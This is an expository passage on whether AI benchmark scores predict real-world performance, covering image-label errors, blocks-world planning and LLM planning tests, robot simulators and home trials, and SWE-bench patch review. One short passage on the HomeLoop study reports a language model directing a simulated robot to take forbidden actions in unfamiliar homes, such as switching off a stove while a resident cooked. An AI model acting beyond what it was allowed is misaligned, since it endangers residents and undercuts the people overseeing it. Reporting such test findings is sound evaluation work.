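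Testers can change the scores of general-purpose models even more by changing how they interpret the answers. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, asked LLaVA-OneVision to choose from a list of 1,000 names. It scored 43 per cent when they marked any answer not on the list as wrong. It scored 62 per cent when it could answer freely and software matched its answer to the nearest category.

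The newer tests contain wrong labels too. Volkov and colleagues estimated that the rebuilt ImageNet test and ObjectNet each have at least 436 wrong labels. They measured how often two models agreed with each other but not with the label, and compared the rate on each test with the rate on the corrected ImageNet. The estimate assumes that the models are equally reliable on all the tests. If the new pictures are harder, two models may make the same mistake more often, so the true number of wrong labels could be lower.

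### Testing the prediction

Suppose a supermarket wants a camera that recognises fruit at the checkout, and a supplier offers a system that scores 88 per cent on ImageNet. None of these experiments measures how often the system will mistake a nectarine in a plastic bag for a peach. Researchers would have to test directly how well ImageNet scores predict accuracy in places like this.

Researchers could choose several dozen settings, such as checkouts, recycling plants and wildlife cameras, and fix a varied group of systems before collecting any pictures. They would use the results from half the settings to work out a formula that predicts accuracy from a benchmark score, and publish its predictions for the other half. The test pictures should be a random sample of what the cameras record, including blurred shots and objects that fit no category. People should label the same pictures under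 the same conditions, because if their accuracy also drops, the cause is more likely to be the pictures than the systems. Recht and colleagues tried a small version of this comparison with CIFAR-10, a simpler image benchmark, and found that people did about as well on the new pictures as on the old ones, even though the models did worse.

If the formula predicted accuracy to within a few points in the remaining settings, a buyer could rely on the benchmark score. If it only ranked the systems correctly, the buyer could use the score only to choose between suppliers. Researchers could also rephotograph the same objects, changing only the angle, background or distance, to show the supplier what to fix.

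## Planning: do methods from toy problems scale up?

In AI, planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. Researchers have long studied it with toy blocks, but critics have long doubted that methods that work on a few blocks will scale to larger problems.

### Three blocks

Gupta and Nau (1992) describe the best-known version of the blocks world in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning*. Every block sits either on the table or on one other block, the table has room for all of them, and the only action is moving a single block. A block is "clear" if nothing is on top of it.

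Each action has preconditions, which must be true beforehand, and effects, which are the facts it changes. To move block X from block Y onto block Z, X and Z must both be clear. Afterwards X is on Z instead of Y, Y is clear, and Z is not.

Suppose block C is on block A, and block B is alone on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. A simple program might achieve one half of the goal and then the other, but either order causes trouble. If it starts by moving C to the table and putting A on B, it can't put B on C without taking A off again. If it starts by putting B on C, A is left at the bottom of a tower of three.

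This problem is the Sussman anomaly. Gerald Sussman made it famous, though Gupta and Nau credit Allen Brown with proposing it. The shortest solution mixes the two halves of the goal:

| Step | Action | Preconditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Move C from A to the table | C is clear | A is clear |
| 2 | Move B from the table onto C | B and C are clear | B is on C, and C is no longer clear |
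| 3 | Move A from the table onto B | A and B are clear | A is on B, and B is on C |

The first step achieves neither half of the goal. It is useful only because it makes A clear.

### The combinatorial explosion

A program could avoid such traps by searching through every arrangement it can reach. Three blocks have only 13 arrangements: six with all three in one tower, six with two stacked and the third alone, and one with all three on the table. Helmert (2026), in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, gives 501 arrangements for five blocks, 58,941,091 for ten, and about 5.9 × 10¹⁷ for eighteen. A program that checked a million arrangements a second would need about a minute for ten blocks and nearly 19,000 years for eighteen.

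The mathematician James Lighthill thought this kind of growth, the "combinatorial explosion", was a general cause of AI's disappointments. Britain's Science Research Council had asked him for an outsider's view of the field. In the *Lighthill Report* (1973), he accepted that some programs did well in table-top worlds, but only when programmers had put in a great deal of human knowledge about the particular problem. He found the results for general-purpose programs wholly discouraging. He admired SHRDLU, but noted that it needed a large computer and very sophisticated programming to hold a slow conversation about a few blocks. He expected the explosion to defeat the same methods on any much wider subject. British academics and funders lost confidence in AI for almost a decade.

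In one of the replies the council published with the report, the psychologist Stuart Sutherland said that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion for years. They dealt with it by using heuristics, rules that direct a search towards promising options, often without guaranteeing a solution. Nobody could yet say how much heuristics could achieve, and Sutherland called Lighthill's pessimism about them "almost an act of faith".

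McCarthy, in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, made the same point about heuristics and questioned one of Lighthill's comparisons. Lighthill had praised conventional engineers for building reliable automatic landing systems for aircraft. McCarthy observed that those systems had radio signals to guide them and a straight runway guaranteed to be clear. To land on a dirt strip without radio, a machine would have to find the strip, distinguish it from a road and watch out for cows.

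Lighthill's best argument was that the knowledge in successful programs came from people. Later planners weakened it by deriving heuristics from the description of the problem. One common method estimates the distance to the goal by assuming that actions never undo anything. In the Sussman anomaly, the program has three possible first moves. The estimate is two more moves if block C goes to the table first, and three after either of the other moves. The program therefore starts by moving C to the table, which is correct, although it was given only the rules for moving blocks. Such estimates can be wrong, so planners still have to search, but often far less.

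### A shared language and a competition

To compare planners, researchers needed to give them the same problems in the same notation. Drew McDermott and a committee provided both for the first International Planning Competition (1998). The notation was the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). In its manual, *PDDL*, Howe, Knoblock and colleagues (1998) hoped the language would encourage researchers to test planners and develop standard sets of problems.

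A PDDL problem has two parts. The domain file lists the types of object, the relations that can hold between them, and the actions with their preconditions and effects. The task file names the particular objects and gives the starting state and the goal. A planner that reads PDDL can switch from stacking blocks to routing delivery lorries without reprogramming.

Five planners took part in the 1998 competition. The main track used Strips, a simple way of describing planning problems that was named after an early planner for the robot Shakey. Its first round had 140 problems, and none of the four entrants solved 52 of them. HSP solved the most, 82, while Blackbox solved 63 but was the fastest on average. IPP came first in the second round with 11 solved, and the organisers declined to name an overall winner. They reported that all the planners did very well by the standards of a few years earlier.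 Many plans had 30 or 40 steps, and some had more than 100.

The competition also gave new methods a fair test. Torralba and Croitoru, in *Planning Systems and the IPC*, recall that one 1998 entrant, HSP, used an early form of heuristic search instead of the two established approaches. Heuristic search later became a leading approach. In *The AIPS-98 Planning Competition* (Long, Kautz and colleagues, 2000), the contestants considered the common language an important step. By 2000 the event had 15 entrants.

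PDDL also limited what the competition could measure. The original version could not describe how long an action takes, so the organisers of the 2002 International Planning Competition extended it. The classical tracks still assume that the planner knows every available action, that the starting description is complete, and that each action always has its stated effects. In a block-stacking problem, for example, blocks never slip and nobody else moves them while the planner is running. These assumptions let software check a plan by following it step by step, but they also remove difficulties the planner would face in the real world, something like McCarthy's prepared runway.

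### The hard part of the blocks world

Researchers used the blocks world for decades before they understood which part of it was difficult. Gupta and Nau showed that finding a plan that works is easy. A program can put every block on the table and then build the required towers from the bottom up. This takes at most two moves per block, so ten blocks never need more than 20 moves. Ten blocks can be arranged in 58,941,091 ways, but the problem is still easy because this method doesn't search through them.

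Finding the shortest plan is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that stays fast on every such problem as the number of blocks grows. Gupta and Nau had asked several prominent planning researchers about the case where the goal fixes every block's position. Some thought finding the shortest plan was obviously easy, and others thought it was obviously difficult.

Planning researchers had valued the blocks world mainly for problems like the Sussman anomaly, where achieving one subgoal undoes another. Gupta and Nau found that a simple program solves the anomaly in the fewest possible moves, and that the difficulty comes instead from what they called deadlocks. Suppose block A is on B and block C is on D, and the goal is to have A on D and C on B. Neither A nor C can go straight to its final place, so one must first go to the table. Either choice works if this is the only deadlock, but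 when many deadlocks overlap, moving the right block may break several at once, and finding the smallest set of extra moves can be very hard.

In *Linear time near-optimal planning in the blocks world*, Slaney and Thiébaux later presented programs that found close to the shortest plans for ten thousand blocks in about a second. In *Blocks World*, they defended such work on the grounds that researchers need to find out why planning problems are hard, and that artificial domains allow both theorems and systematic experiments. Their results support that defence, but they also mean that finding a valid blocks-world plan is little evidence that a planner can cope with the combinatorial explosion.

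### Language models and disguised blocks

Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues created *PlanBench* (2022) to test whether language models could plan. An example in *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) tells the model in English that it may pick up or unstack one block at a time, describes the blocks, and asks for a plan that puts the blue block on the orange one.

The researchers also disguised the blocks world, borrowing an idea from McDermott, who in 1998 had put a domain with obscure names into the competition to check that planners didn't depend on a familiar subject. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) describes two disguises for a "Mystery" version of the blocks world. One gives the actions and relations misleading names, such as "attack" for picking up a block, and the other uses random strings. The logic stays the same, so a classical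 planner, which searches using only the formal description, does equally well on all three versions.

GPT-4 did much worse on blocks problems when the names were disguised. According to a later version of *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, it solved 210 of 600 ordinary problems, one of 600 with misleading names and none with random names. *PlanBench* reports slightly better scores on the disguised problems, 26 and 12 out of 600 respectively, and concludes that GPT-4's success on ordinary blocks problems probably came more from matching patterns than from reasoning.

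The drop shows that GPT-4 relied heavily on familiar words. It doesn't prove that the model couldn't reason at all, since a person might also struggle with rules about attacking objects. But *PlanBench* also reports that GPT-4 did not reliably do better on problems with shorter solutions. If it had been working through each plan step by step, shorter plans should have given it fewer chances to go wrong.

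By September 2024, the best conventional language model in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) solved 62.6 per cent of the standard problems, but such models still did very badly on the disguised ones. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports that OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 97.8 per cent on the standard problems, 52.8 per cent on those disguised with misleading names and 37.3 per cent on those disguised with random names. These problems had only three to five blocks and needed two to 16 steps, so even a perfect score would have been weak evidence that a model could solve larger ones.

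### Language models against classical planners

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, set much harder problems, and later updated their comparison with a 2026 model. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 planning competition. The blocks tasks had up to 477 blocks, and some needed plans of more than 1,000 steps. Each language model received the PDDL files and had one attempt per task, without tools, and software checked every plan it produced. Three classical planners had 30 minutes per task on an ordinary processor. The researchers then replaced all the names with random strings and tested the language models again.

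| System | Solved with normal names (of 360) | Solved with random names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (classical) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

The best models no longer show the earlier failures. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks than any of the three classical planners. Using random names reduced its total by only 14 tasks but reduced DeepSeek-R1's by 64, so some models still depended heavily on familiar words.

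Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning showed that it often recognised a disguised domain from its structure. It consistently identified four of the eight, including the blocks world, and never identified the other four. Random names lowered its total by seven tasks in both groups. If it had been relying on remembered solutions, its total should have fallen more in the domains it didn't recognise. This is good evidence that it wasn't simply recalling familiar domains, although its training data may still have included similar problems.

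The model's lead over the classical planners depends on the mix of domains. It solved 21 more tasks than Scorpion Maidu at making sandwiches for children with allergies and 15 more at collecting spanners, both of which involve repetitive sequences of actions. It solved 15 fewer at coordinating planetary rovers and nine fewer at running a lift. An engineer who used the best of the three classical planners for each domain would have solved 253 tasks, eight more than the model.

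On the blocks tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34 of 45, often by unstacking everything onto the table and then building the towers. This is the simple method from Gupta and Nau's paper, so the result shows that the model can follow a method accurately through a very long plan, but not that it can search well. The classical planners, which didn't have this method, solved between 26 and 29. Decades earlier, Slaney and Thiébaux's specialised programs had handled far more blocks in a second. Lighthill was right that knowledge of a particular problem helps enormously, but he didn't foresee that a general-purpose program could supply some of that knowledge without a programmer's help.

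Language models also use far more computing power. The classical planners typically solved tasks within seconds on one processor core, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of memory on specialised chips. Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, but note that classical planners still have a decisive advantage at finding the shortest one.

Smaller models may have a more specific weakness. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, gave models with up to 27 billion parameters 1,040 questions about parts of planning, such as whether an action is possible or whether a state can ever come about. They compared several statistical explanations of the scores. The one they preferred gives the chance of a correct answer as

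σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂).

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are a model's levels of two separate abilities, b₁ and b₂ are how much of each the question demands, and σ converts each difference into a probability. Because the formula multiplies the two probabilities, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. If they are 0.9 and 0.2, the chance of a correct answer is 0.18.

The first ability is roughly checking individual actions and their immediate results. The second is working out what can be reached and which facts every successful plan must make true at some point. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first but hardly changed the second. The study left out the largest models, so it can't show whether Gemini 3.1 Pro has the same weakness. It does show that an average planning score can rise while one necessary ability barely improves.

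### When nobody has written the problem down

In all these tests, as in the monkey-and-bananas problem that Brooks criticised, a person had already decided which details mattered. Researchers are now trying to get language models to do more of that work. *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in off-the-shelf LLMs* (2025) tested twenty models and found that some could write missing actions for a PDDL domain and might help turn plain instructions into PDDL problems. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) introduced a benchmark in which models translate plain-language descriptions into PDDL and a planner checks whether the result can be used.

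Such benchmarks test the translation of a description that somebody has already written. A planner also can't detect whether a usable PDDL file matches the room. Suppose a model describes the shelf in a stranger's kitchen and leaves out the fact that the vase is fragile. The planner may then produce a plan that balances the vase on a pile of blocks, and the checking software will accept it. Sutherland warned about this in 1973, well before Brooks, arguing that researchers need machines that take input directly from the real world.

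An experiment in, say, fifty cluttered storerooms could measure how much a system's success at planning depends on the description it is given. The task would be to clear a path to the fire exit without damaging anything or blocking another door. In one version, the system would receive an expert's PDDL description of the room; in another, a full description in English; and in the hardest, only the request and a camera it could direct around the room. A person would carry out the system's instructions exactly, so that a robot's clumsy gripper couldn't affect the result. In some rooms, a box would turn out to be too heavy to lift, or somebody would move one halfway through, and the system would have to notice and change its plan.

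Judges would inspect the room afterwards instead of checking the plan against a file. The organisers would reset both the room and the system between versions, so that the system couldn't learn from an earlier attempt. They would also ask people to direct the work using the same camera, to confirm that it shows enough for the task. If a system cleared 45 rooms with the expert's description and 20 with the camera, most of its success would have depended on the expert. If it cleared nearly as many with the camera as with the description, including rooms where something went wrong, its planning ability would have carried over to problems that nobody had written down for it.

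## Robotics: does success on a test course carry over to unfamiliar places?

Researchers at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) developed Shakey, a wheeled robot with a television camera, between 1966 and 1972, and wrote the planner Strips for it. SRI's *Shakey the Robot* describes it as the first mobile robot able to perceive and reason about its surroundings, though its builders had designed those surroundings to be easy to perceive.

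### Shakey's painted rooms

*Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) reprints project reports that call Shakey's rooms "real, but contrived". The team had blocks and wedges specially built and painted them plain red, grey or white. It had first used black for contrast, but black reflected too little light for the robot's range-finder. The floor tiles had no visible markings, and a dark strip ran along the bottom of the walls, which were about as bright as the floor. Evenly spaced ceiling lights and pale walls almost eliminated shadows. Even there, according to Moravec (1998) in *Shakey the robot*, Shakey needed hours, on a very good day, to plan and carry out a block-pushing job.

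Shakey's team wanted to study how programs could direct a robot, so it relied on existing vision methods rather than doing extensive research on vision. The rooms suited that experiment, but success in them was weak evidence about how Shakey would manage elsewhere. The team knew this, and it called its first step towards general vision "very small indeed". Its goal was a machine that could work independently in realistic surroundings.

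### Soccer fields, a desert and a disaster course

Later contests simplified the world in different ways. RoboCup, a yearly robot soccer contest, began in 1997. Its goal is a robot team that can beat the human World Cup winners by 2050. The early fields had walls, coloured goals and a bright orange ball. The organisers gradually removed the walls and colour coding, and introduced ordinary-looking balls and artificial grass. Teams whose robots had relied on the colour orange to find the ball then needed a better method. But the field is still flat, with lines in known places, and the rules limit what can happen on it.

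DARPA's desert races used rough ground that nobody had built for robots. In 2004 no vehicle got further than about 7 miles along a 142-mile course. In 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, and the fastest, Stanford's Stanley, took just under seven hours. The vehicles had to find the road and avoid rocks and ditches, but they didn't have to choose a route or predict what other drivers would do, because the organisers gave them the route as a list of coordinates and kept other traffic away.

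The DARPA Robotics Challenge of 2015 was a response to the Fukushima nuclear accident. Robots had to drive a vehicle, open a door, turn a valve, cross rubble and climb stairs, and many of them fell over. The tasks were physically harder than driving through a desert, but human operators made many of the decisions over a radio link that DARPA deliberately disrupted. The winning robot, from the South Korean university KAIST, completed all eight tasks in under 45 minutes. It could kneel and roll on wheels, a sensible design that reduced its risk of falling but might help less in a building full of debris.

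### From the desert to the street

In 2007 DARPA moved its race to a closed air base with streets, junctions and other moving cars, but no pedestrians or traffic lights. Six vehicles finished. Google hired several leading engineers from the races and in 2009 started a driverless car project, which later became Waymo. In October 2020, 15 years after the first vehicles finished the desert course, Waymo opened a fully driverless taxi service to the public around Phoenix, Arizona.

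By September 2025 Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver, with roughly 90 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than Waymo would expect from human drivers in the same places. By February 2026 the company was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six US metropolitan areas. The races had correctly suggested that driverless cars were possible, but they were little help in predicting how long the remaining development would take.

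Waymo mapped its service areas in detail, spent years testing with safety drivers, simulated billions of miles of driving, and opened one area at a time. It also employs remote staff who respond when cars send requests for help. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off many traffic lights. The cars could treat a dark light as a stop sign, but some sent requests for staff to confirm this, the requests piled up, and stationary cars blocked streets. Waymo's record is therefore strong evidence that its cars drive safely in the areas it serves, but weaker evidence that they can drive unaided in unfamiliar places, because they sometimes depend on remote staff.

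A home robot can't rely on all the same methods as a self-driving car. Few homes have detailed maps, and no standard rules govern how people move around a kitchen. To be useful, a home robot also has to handle objects all day, while a car mainly has to avoid touching them.

### Why robot researchers use simulators

Engineers call the program that controls a robot a policy. Many recent policies are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers usually start with a model trained on pictures and text, then train it further on demonstrations by people operating robots.

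Measuring such a policy takes many attempts. If it succeeds about half the time, 400 attempts give a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, and someone has to put the objects back after each attempt. In *PolaRiS*, Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note that real robots also wear out and that people struggle to recreate starting conditions. A simulator can repeat those conditions exactly and run many attempts at once. *RoboCasa365* (2026) offers 365 everyday tasks in 2,500 simulated kitchen scenes, far more than a laboratory could build.

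### High scores on LIBERO

LIBERO is a widely used simulator benchmark in which a robot arm moves household objects. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that LIBERO's test tasks were almost identical to its training tasks. The instructions, objects and backgrounds were the same, and the starting positions differed only slightly.

Researchers tested three policies that scored above 90 per cent on the standard benchmark. When they moved the objects further or changed the task, success fell to nearly zero. In one task, the robot was told to put salad dressing in a basket. When they replaced the dressing with alphabet soup, the robot reached for the soup, and when they removed it, the robot grasped at empty air. It made almost the same movements when the instruction was "xxx". A policy could put a bowl on the stove or turn the stove on, but failed when one instruction asked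 for both.

Recolouring objects or rewording instructions reduced success less. Zhou and colleagues didn't count this as understanding, since rewording instructions has no effect on a robot that ignores them. The policies had learned a shortcut, much like an image classifier that recognises boats by the water around them. The policies also differed in a way the standard scores didn't show. On one group of tasks with moved objects, π0.5 still succeeded 38 per cent of the time, while the other two scored zero.

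Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MOR*, tested seven policies under 22 kinds of disturbance, such as blurred images, delayed movements and irrelevant words in the instruction. Success rates ranged from 79 to 97 per cent without disturbances and from 40 to 63 per cent with them. AVA-VLA and GR00T-N1.7 both scored 95 per cent without disturbances, but averaged 50 and 57 per cent with them. Irrelevant words almost eliminated success for two of the seven policies, while the other five kept most of theirs. Blocking part of the camera's view did the most harm on average, reducing success to about a third of its usual level.

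These losses are smaller than the collapses of 2025, but this doesn't show that policies have improved. Chen and colleagues did not test changing a task's goal or moving the objects to new starting places, which were two of the changes that hurt performance most in the earlier study.

### Measuring agreement with real robots

To check a simulator, researchers run the same policies in it and on real robots. Let Rᵢ be the real success rate of policy i, and Sᵢ its simulated rate. The usual measure of agreement is the Pearson correlation:

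r = Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)(Sᵢ − S̄) / √(Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² × Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)²)

R̄ and S̄ are the averages over all the policies. r is 1 if the pairs of scores lie exactly on a rising straight line. A simulator that scores every policy 20 points too high can therefore still have a perfect correlation. A high r is a reason to trust the simulator's comparisons between policies, but not its success rates.

Another measure, the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), is based on how the simulator ranks the policies. For each policy, researchers find the others that the simulator wrongly places above or below it, and take the largest gap in real-world success rate between that policy and any of them, or zero if there are none. They then average these values over all the policies.

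Suppose three policies succeed 80, 60 and 30 per cent of the time on real robots, and 95, 97 and 70 per cent in a simulator. The correlation is high, at 0.89, but the simulator reverses the order of the best two. A buyer who relied on it would choose a policy that succeeds 60 per cent of the time on real robots instead of 80. The MMRV is (20 + 20 + 0) / 3, or about 13 points.

Jain and colleagues found that LIBERO scores were a poor guide to performance on a real robot arm. Nearly all the policies they tested scored between 90 and 95 per cent on LIBERO, but they ranged from good to bad on the real arm. PolaRiS instead turns a few minutes of video of a real place into a simulated copy. Across six places, the correlation between simulated and real results averaged 0.9, with a low of 0.81. The policies first needed some extra training on simulated pictures, because small differences in lighting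 and shadow had made the comparison unreliable. Jain and colleagues say PolaRiS doesn't entirely replace real tests, partly because simulators still model soft objects and complicated contact poorly.

Other simulators use a video model to predict what the robot's cameras would see after each movement. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) reports that a Google simulator correctly ranked eight versions of a policy. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.989 with a real-robot leaderboard over eight policies, using about 100 hours of computing on one high-end chip. But Jain and colleagues found that an openly available video model often mispredicted what happened when the robot touched an object, so it ranked policies wrongly.

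Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, calculated how much a buyer could lose by trusting such correlations. With K policies and a correlation of r, the loss from picking the simulator's favourite on each task is at most

√(K(1 − r²) / 2),

where 1 is the whole scoring scale. With eight policies and an r of 0.989, this rules out only losses above about 30 points. Viola also examined 51 published correlations from eleven robot-evaluation papers, and none guaranteed a choice within five points of the best policy on each task.

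This is a worst case, which occurs only if the simulator's errors fall where they do the most harm. When Viola simulated random errors instead, the guarantee was between 31 and 180 times as large as the average loss. High correlations are therefore reasonable evidence for choosing a policy to develop further, but a company about to sell thousands of robots should still test the chosen policy on real ones.

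### Comparing real robots at seven universities

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) tests robot policies in varied surroundings without requiring identical laboratories. An evaluator receives two policies without knowing which they are, arranges any scene and chooses any suitable task. Each policy attempts the task once from nearly the same starting position. The evaluator then scores each policy's progress from 0 to 100 and says which was better. A statistical model combines these judgments into a ranking and allows for some tasks being harder than others.

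RoboArena ranked seven policies using 612 comparisons between pairs of them, made by evaluators at seven universities. To check the ranking, the evaluators also ran the other five policies on each task, for a total of 4,284 attempts. RoboArena's ranking came closer to the ranking from all these attempts than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks did, and about 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking. The check favoured RoboArena somewhat because it used tasks chosen by RoboArena's own evaluators. Still, the result is good evidence that varied tasks matter more than identical conditions when researchers compare general-purpose policies.

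Safety and labour limit this approach. A trained person first tries each new policy, ready to stop the robot before it damages anything. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that volunteers often left their assigned evaluations unfinished, and that the leaderboard now marks policies that have had few trials. All the robots were also the same model of arm on a movable table, so the results don't show whether a robot could get through a doorway.

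### A hundred household chores

The BEHAVIOR Challenge tests robots on whole chores in simulated houses, from turning on a radio to cooking a meal. The 2026 contest had 100 tasks in seven houses and supplied 20,000 human demonstrations. Its *Challenge Leaderboard* ranks entries by Q-score, the fraction of a task's goals that the robot achieves. A robot that puts away two of three cups would score 0.67 without completing the task.

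*One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) describes the ninth-placed entry, from the team that won in 2025. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes the runner-up. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) gives results for another system on the contest's public test cases.

| System | Tasks | Q-score | Tasks fully completed |
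|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 winner | 50 | 0.260 | |
| Larchenko and colleagues, learned policy | Same 50 | 0.371 | |
| Larchenko and colleagues, contest entry | 100 | 0.446 | 27.3% |
| He and colleagues, private test | 100 | 0.615 | 41.2% |
| *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence*, public test | 100 | 0.641 | 45.4% |

The rise from 0.260 to 0.371 is the best evidence of progress, because the tasks were the same and the 2026 time limit was stricter. Other methods scored higher in the later rows, but those rows also include 50 new tasks.

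Some of the improvement came from general-purpose AI. Larchenko and colleagues let GPT-6 Astra control the robot on 14 tasks, using tools for looking and moving. It averaged 0.639, against 0.108 for their learned policy. They had picked tasks on which GPT-6 Astra did better in trials, so the gap exaggerates its overall advantage. In another team's test, described by He and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra completed 37 per cent of the 100 tasks, with one attempt at each. Preparation and the attempt together averaged more than 400 minutes per task.

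These chores are much closer to housework than moving a bottle into a basket. But every team can train on 200 demonstrations of each test task, so BEHAVIOR doesn't show whether a robot can do a chore nobody has demonstrated.

### Moving to a new place

*HomeLoop* (2026) tested the effect of changing only the home. The language model Gemma directed a simulated robot in a main house and ten other homes. The researchers used only combinations of home and task that a scripted program could complete, so an impossible layout couldn't explain a failure. In the other homes, Gemma succeeded in 73 of 174 cases, or 42 per cent, compared with the 60 per cent expected from its results on the same tasks in the main house.

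In 15 of these cases, Gemma also did things it wasn't allowed to do, compared with none in the main house. It switched off the stove in seven of the eight homes where a resident was cooking. Each combination had only one attempt, so some of the changes may be due to chance, but a tester who used only the main house would have missed this hazard.

Real robots show similar drops. *RhinoVLA Technical Report* (2026) reports a success rate of 58 per cent in familiar settings and 24 per cent with a different robot, workspace or arrangement of objects. For folding towels, the rates were 67 and 43 per cent. In *Look Before You Move* (2026), a system trained in simulation succeeded in 38 per cent of its attempts to fetch and place objects in real office rooms, with no further training.

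More varied training may narrow the gap. Physical Intelligence reported in 2025 that its policy π0.5 could clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. After training in about 100 places, it did nearly as well as a version that had also trained in the test setting. But the company tested it in only a few homes, too few to estimate how often it would fail in others.

### Cost, safety, repeatability and realism

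No single test is cheap, safe, repeatable and realistic all at once. In a simulator, a robot can make a dangerous mistake repeatedly without hurting anyone, but the simulator includes only the dangers its designers thought of. Tests in a real home can reveal dangers they missed, but it would be irresponsible to test an unproven robot there around young children.

| Test | Advantages | Disadvantages | Claim that good results support |
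|---|---|---|---|
| Standard simulator benchmark | Cheap, safe and exactly repeatable | May reward memory; simplifies contact and soft objects | The policy can do these tasks in this simulator |
| Simulated copy of a real place | Cheap and safe once built | Needs real trials to check it | One policy is probably better than another in that place |
| Real robots in laboratories | Real objects and physics | Slow; needs supervision; hard to repeat exactly | The policy can handle similar objects and scenes |
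| Trials in unfamiliar homes | Includes clutter, pets and residents | Expensive; may cause damage or injury | The policy works in about this share of similar homes |
| Long public service | Reveals rare failures | Dangerous if it starts too early | The system has this accident rate where it operates |

Developers can use the tests in this order to discard weak policies cheaply and keep people away from robots that fail in simulation. This saves money only if the early tests rank policies correctly, and LIBERO misranked the policies that Jain and colleagues tested.

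### What would show that a robot is reliable at home?

Testers could choose several hundred homes at random from the region where a company wants to sell its robot, including cramped flats and homes with children or dogs. The company would freeze the software beforehand and would not map the rooms, tidy them or record demonstrations there. For three months, residents would ask for whatever chores they wanted. The testers would count completed chores, breakages, injuries and every request for human help, including help from remote staff. They would also record when the robot interfered with something it should have left alone, as Gemma did with the stove.

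The number of homes matters more than the number of chores, because a thousand attempts in one kitchen all involve the same floor and cupboards. Suppose each home independently has a chance p of a serious accident during the trial. The chance of no accidents in n homes is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, so if 300 homes had no accidents, we could be 95 per cent confident that the risk is below about 1 in 100 homes. For a product in a million homes, that could still mean 10,000 serious accidents every three months. A trial in 3,000 homes could lower the limit to about 1 in 1,000, but it would be reckless to run one before smaller, supervised trials.

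The robot will also look better than it is if people with cluttered homes refuse to take part, so the testers should record who refuses and try to include similar households. They should also report results for each home, since a robot that completes 90 per cent of chores on average may fail nearly all of them in one home out of ten.

Finally, the company should publish a predicted success rate for another region, whose homes it had not used in training, then repeat the trial there. If the prediction held and the robot needed no more help than before, buyers would have good reason to expect it to work in homes where nobody had tested it.

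## Office and software work: do agents' scores predict useful work?

Testers can give every software agent an identical copy of a company's files, which is easier than giving every robot the same messy kitchen. Benchmark builders have therefore been able to use real work as test material. The best-known example is SWE-bench, which Carlos Jimenez and colleagues released in 2023.

### From bug report to score

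SWE-bench takes its problems from twelve open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. A proposed change is called a patch, and the maintainers, who run the project, decide whether to merge it into the official code. The benchmark's builders looked for bugs that somebody had already fixed, then went back to the code as it was before each fix.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) includes a simple example from Django, a toolkit for building websites. A user had reported that Django accepted usernames ending in an invisible line break. A test on this bug works as follows:

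1. The agent receives the text of the bug report and the project's repository, which is its whole collection of code.
2. It finds the code responsible, edits it and submits a patch. The original repair only changed the endings of two text patterns.
3. Software applies the patch and runs tests that the agent has never seen. Some fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is gone. Others passed before and must still pass, which shows that the patch hasn't broken something else.
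4. The agent gets credit only if every test passes. Its score is the percentage of problems it solves.

Some of the original 2,294 SWE-bench problems were unfair or impossible. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Leading AI companies then regularly reported their models' scores on it.

The bugs are real, but the benchmark leaves out much of a programmer's job. Somebody has already decided that the bug is worth fixing and written it down, and the agent never has to ask the person who reported it what they meant. The agent's patch can also pass without anybody wanting it.

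### Would maintainers accept the patches?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested the last of these differences in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. Of these patches, 265 had passed the hidden tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches that people had written and the projects had merged. They were not told which patches came from AI.

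The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of the human patches, although all of them had originally been accepted. METR treated this rate as the most an agent could be expected to achieve, so it divided each agent's acceptance rate by 68 per cent. If maintainers would merge an agent's patches for 34 per cent of the bugs, its adjusted score is 50 per cent.
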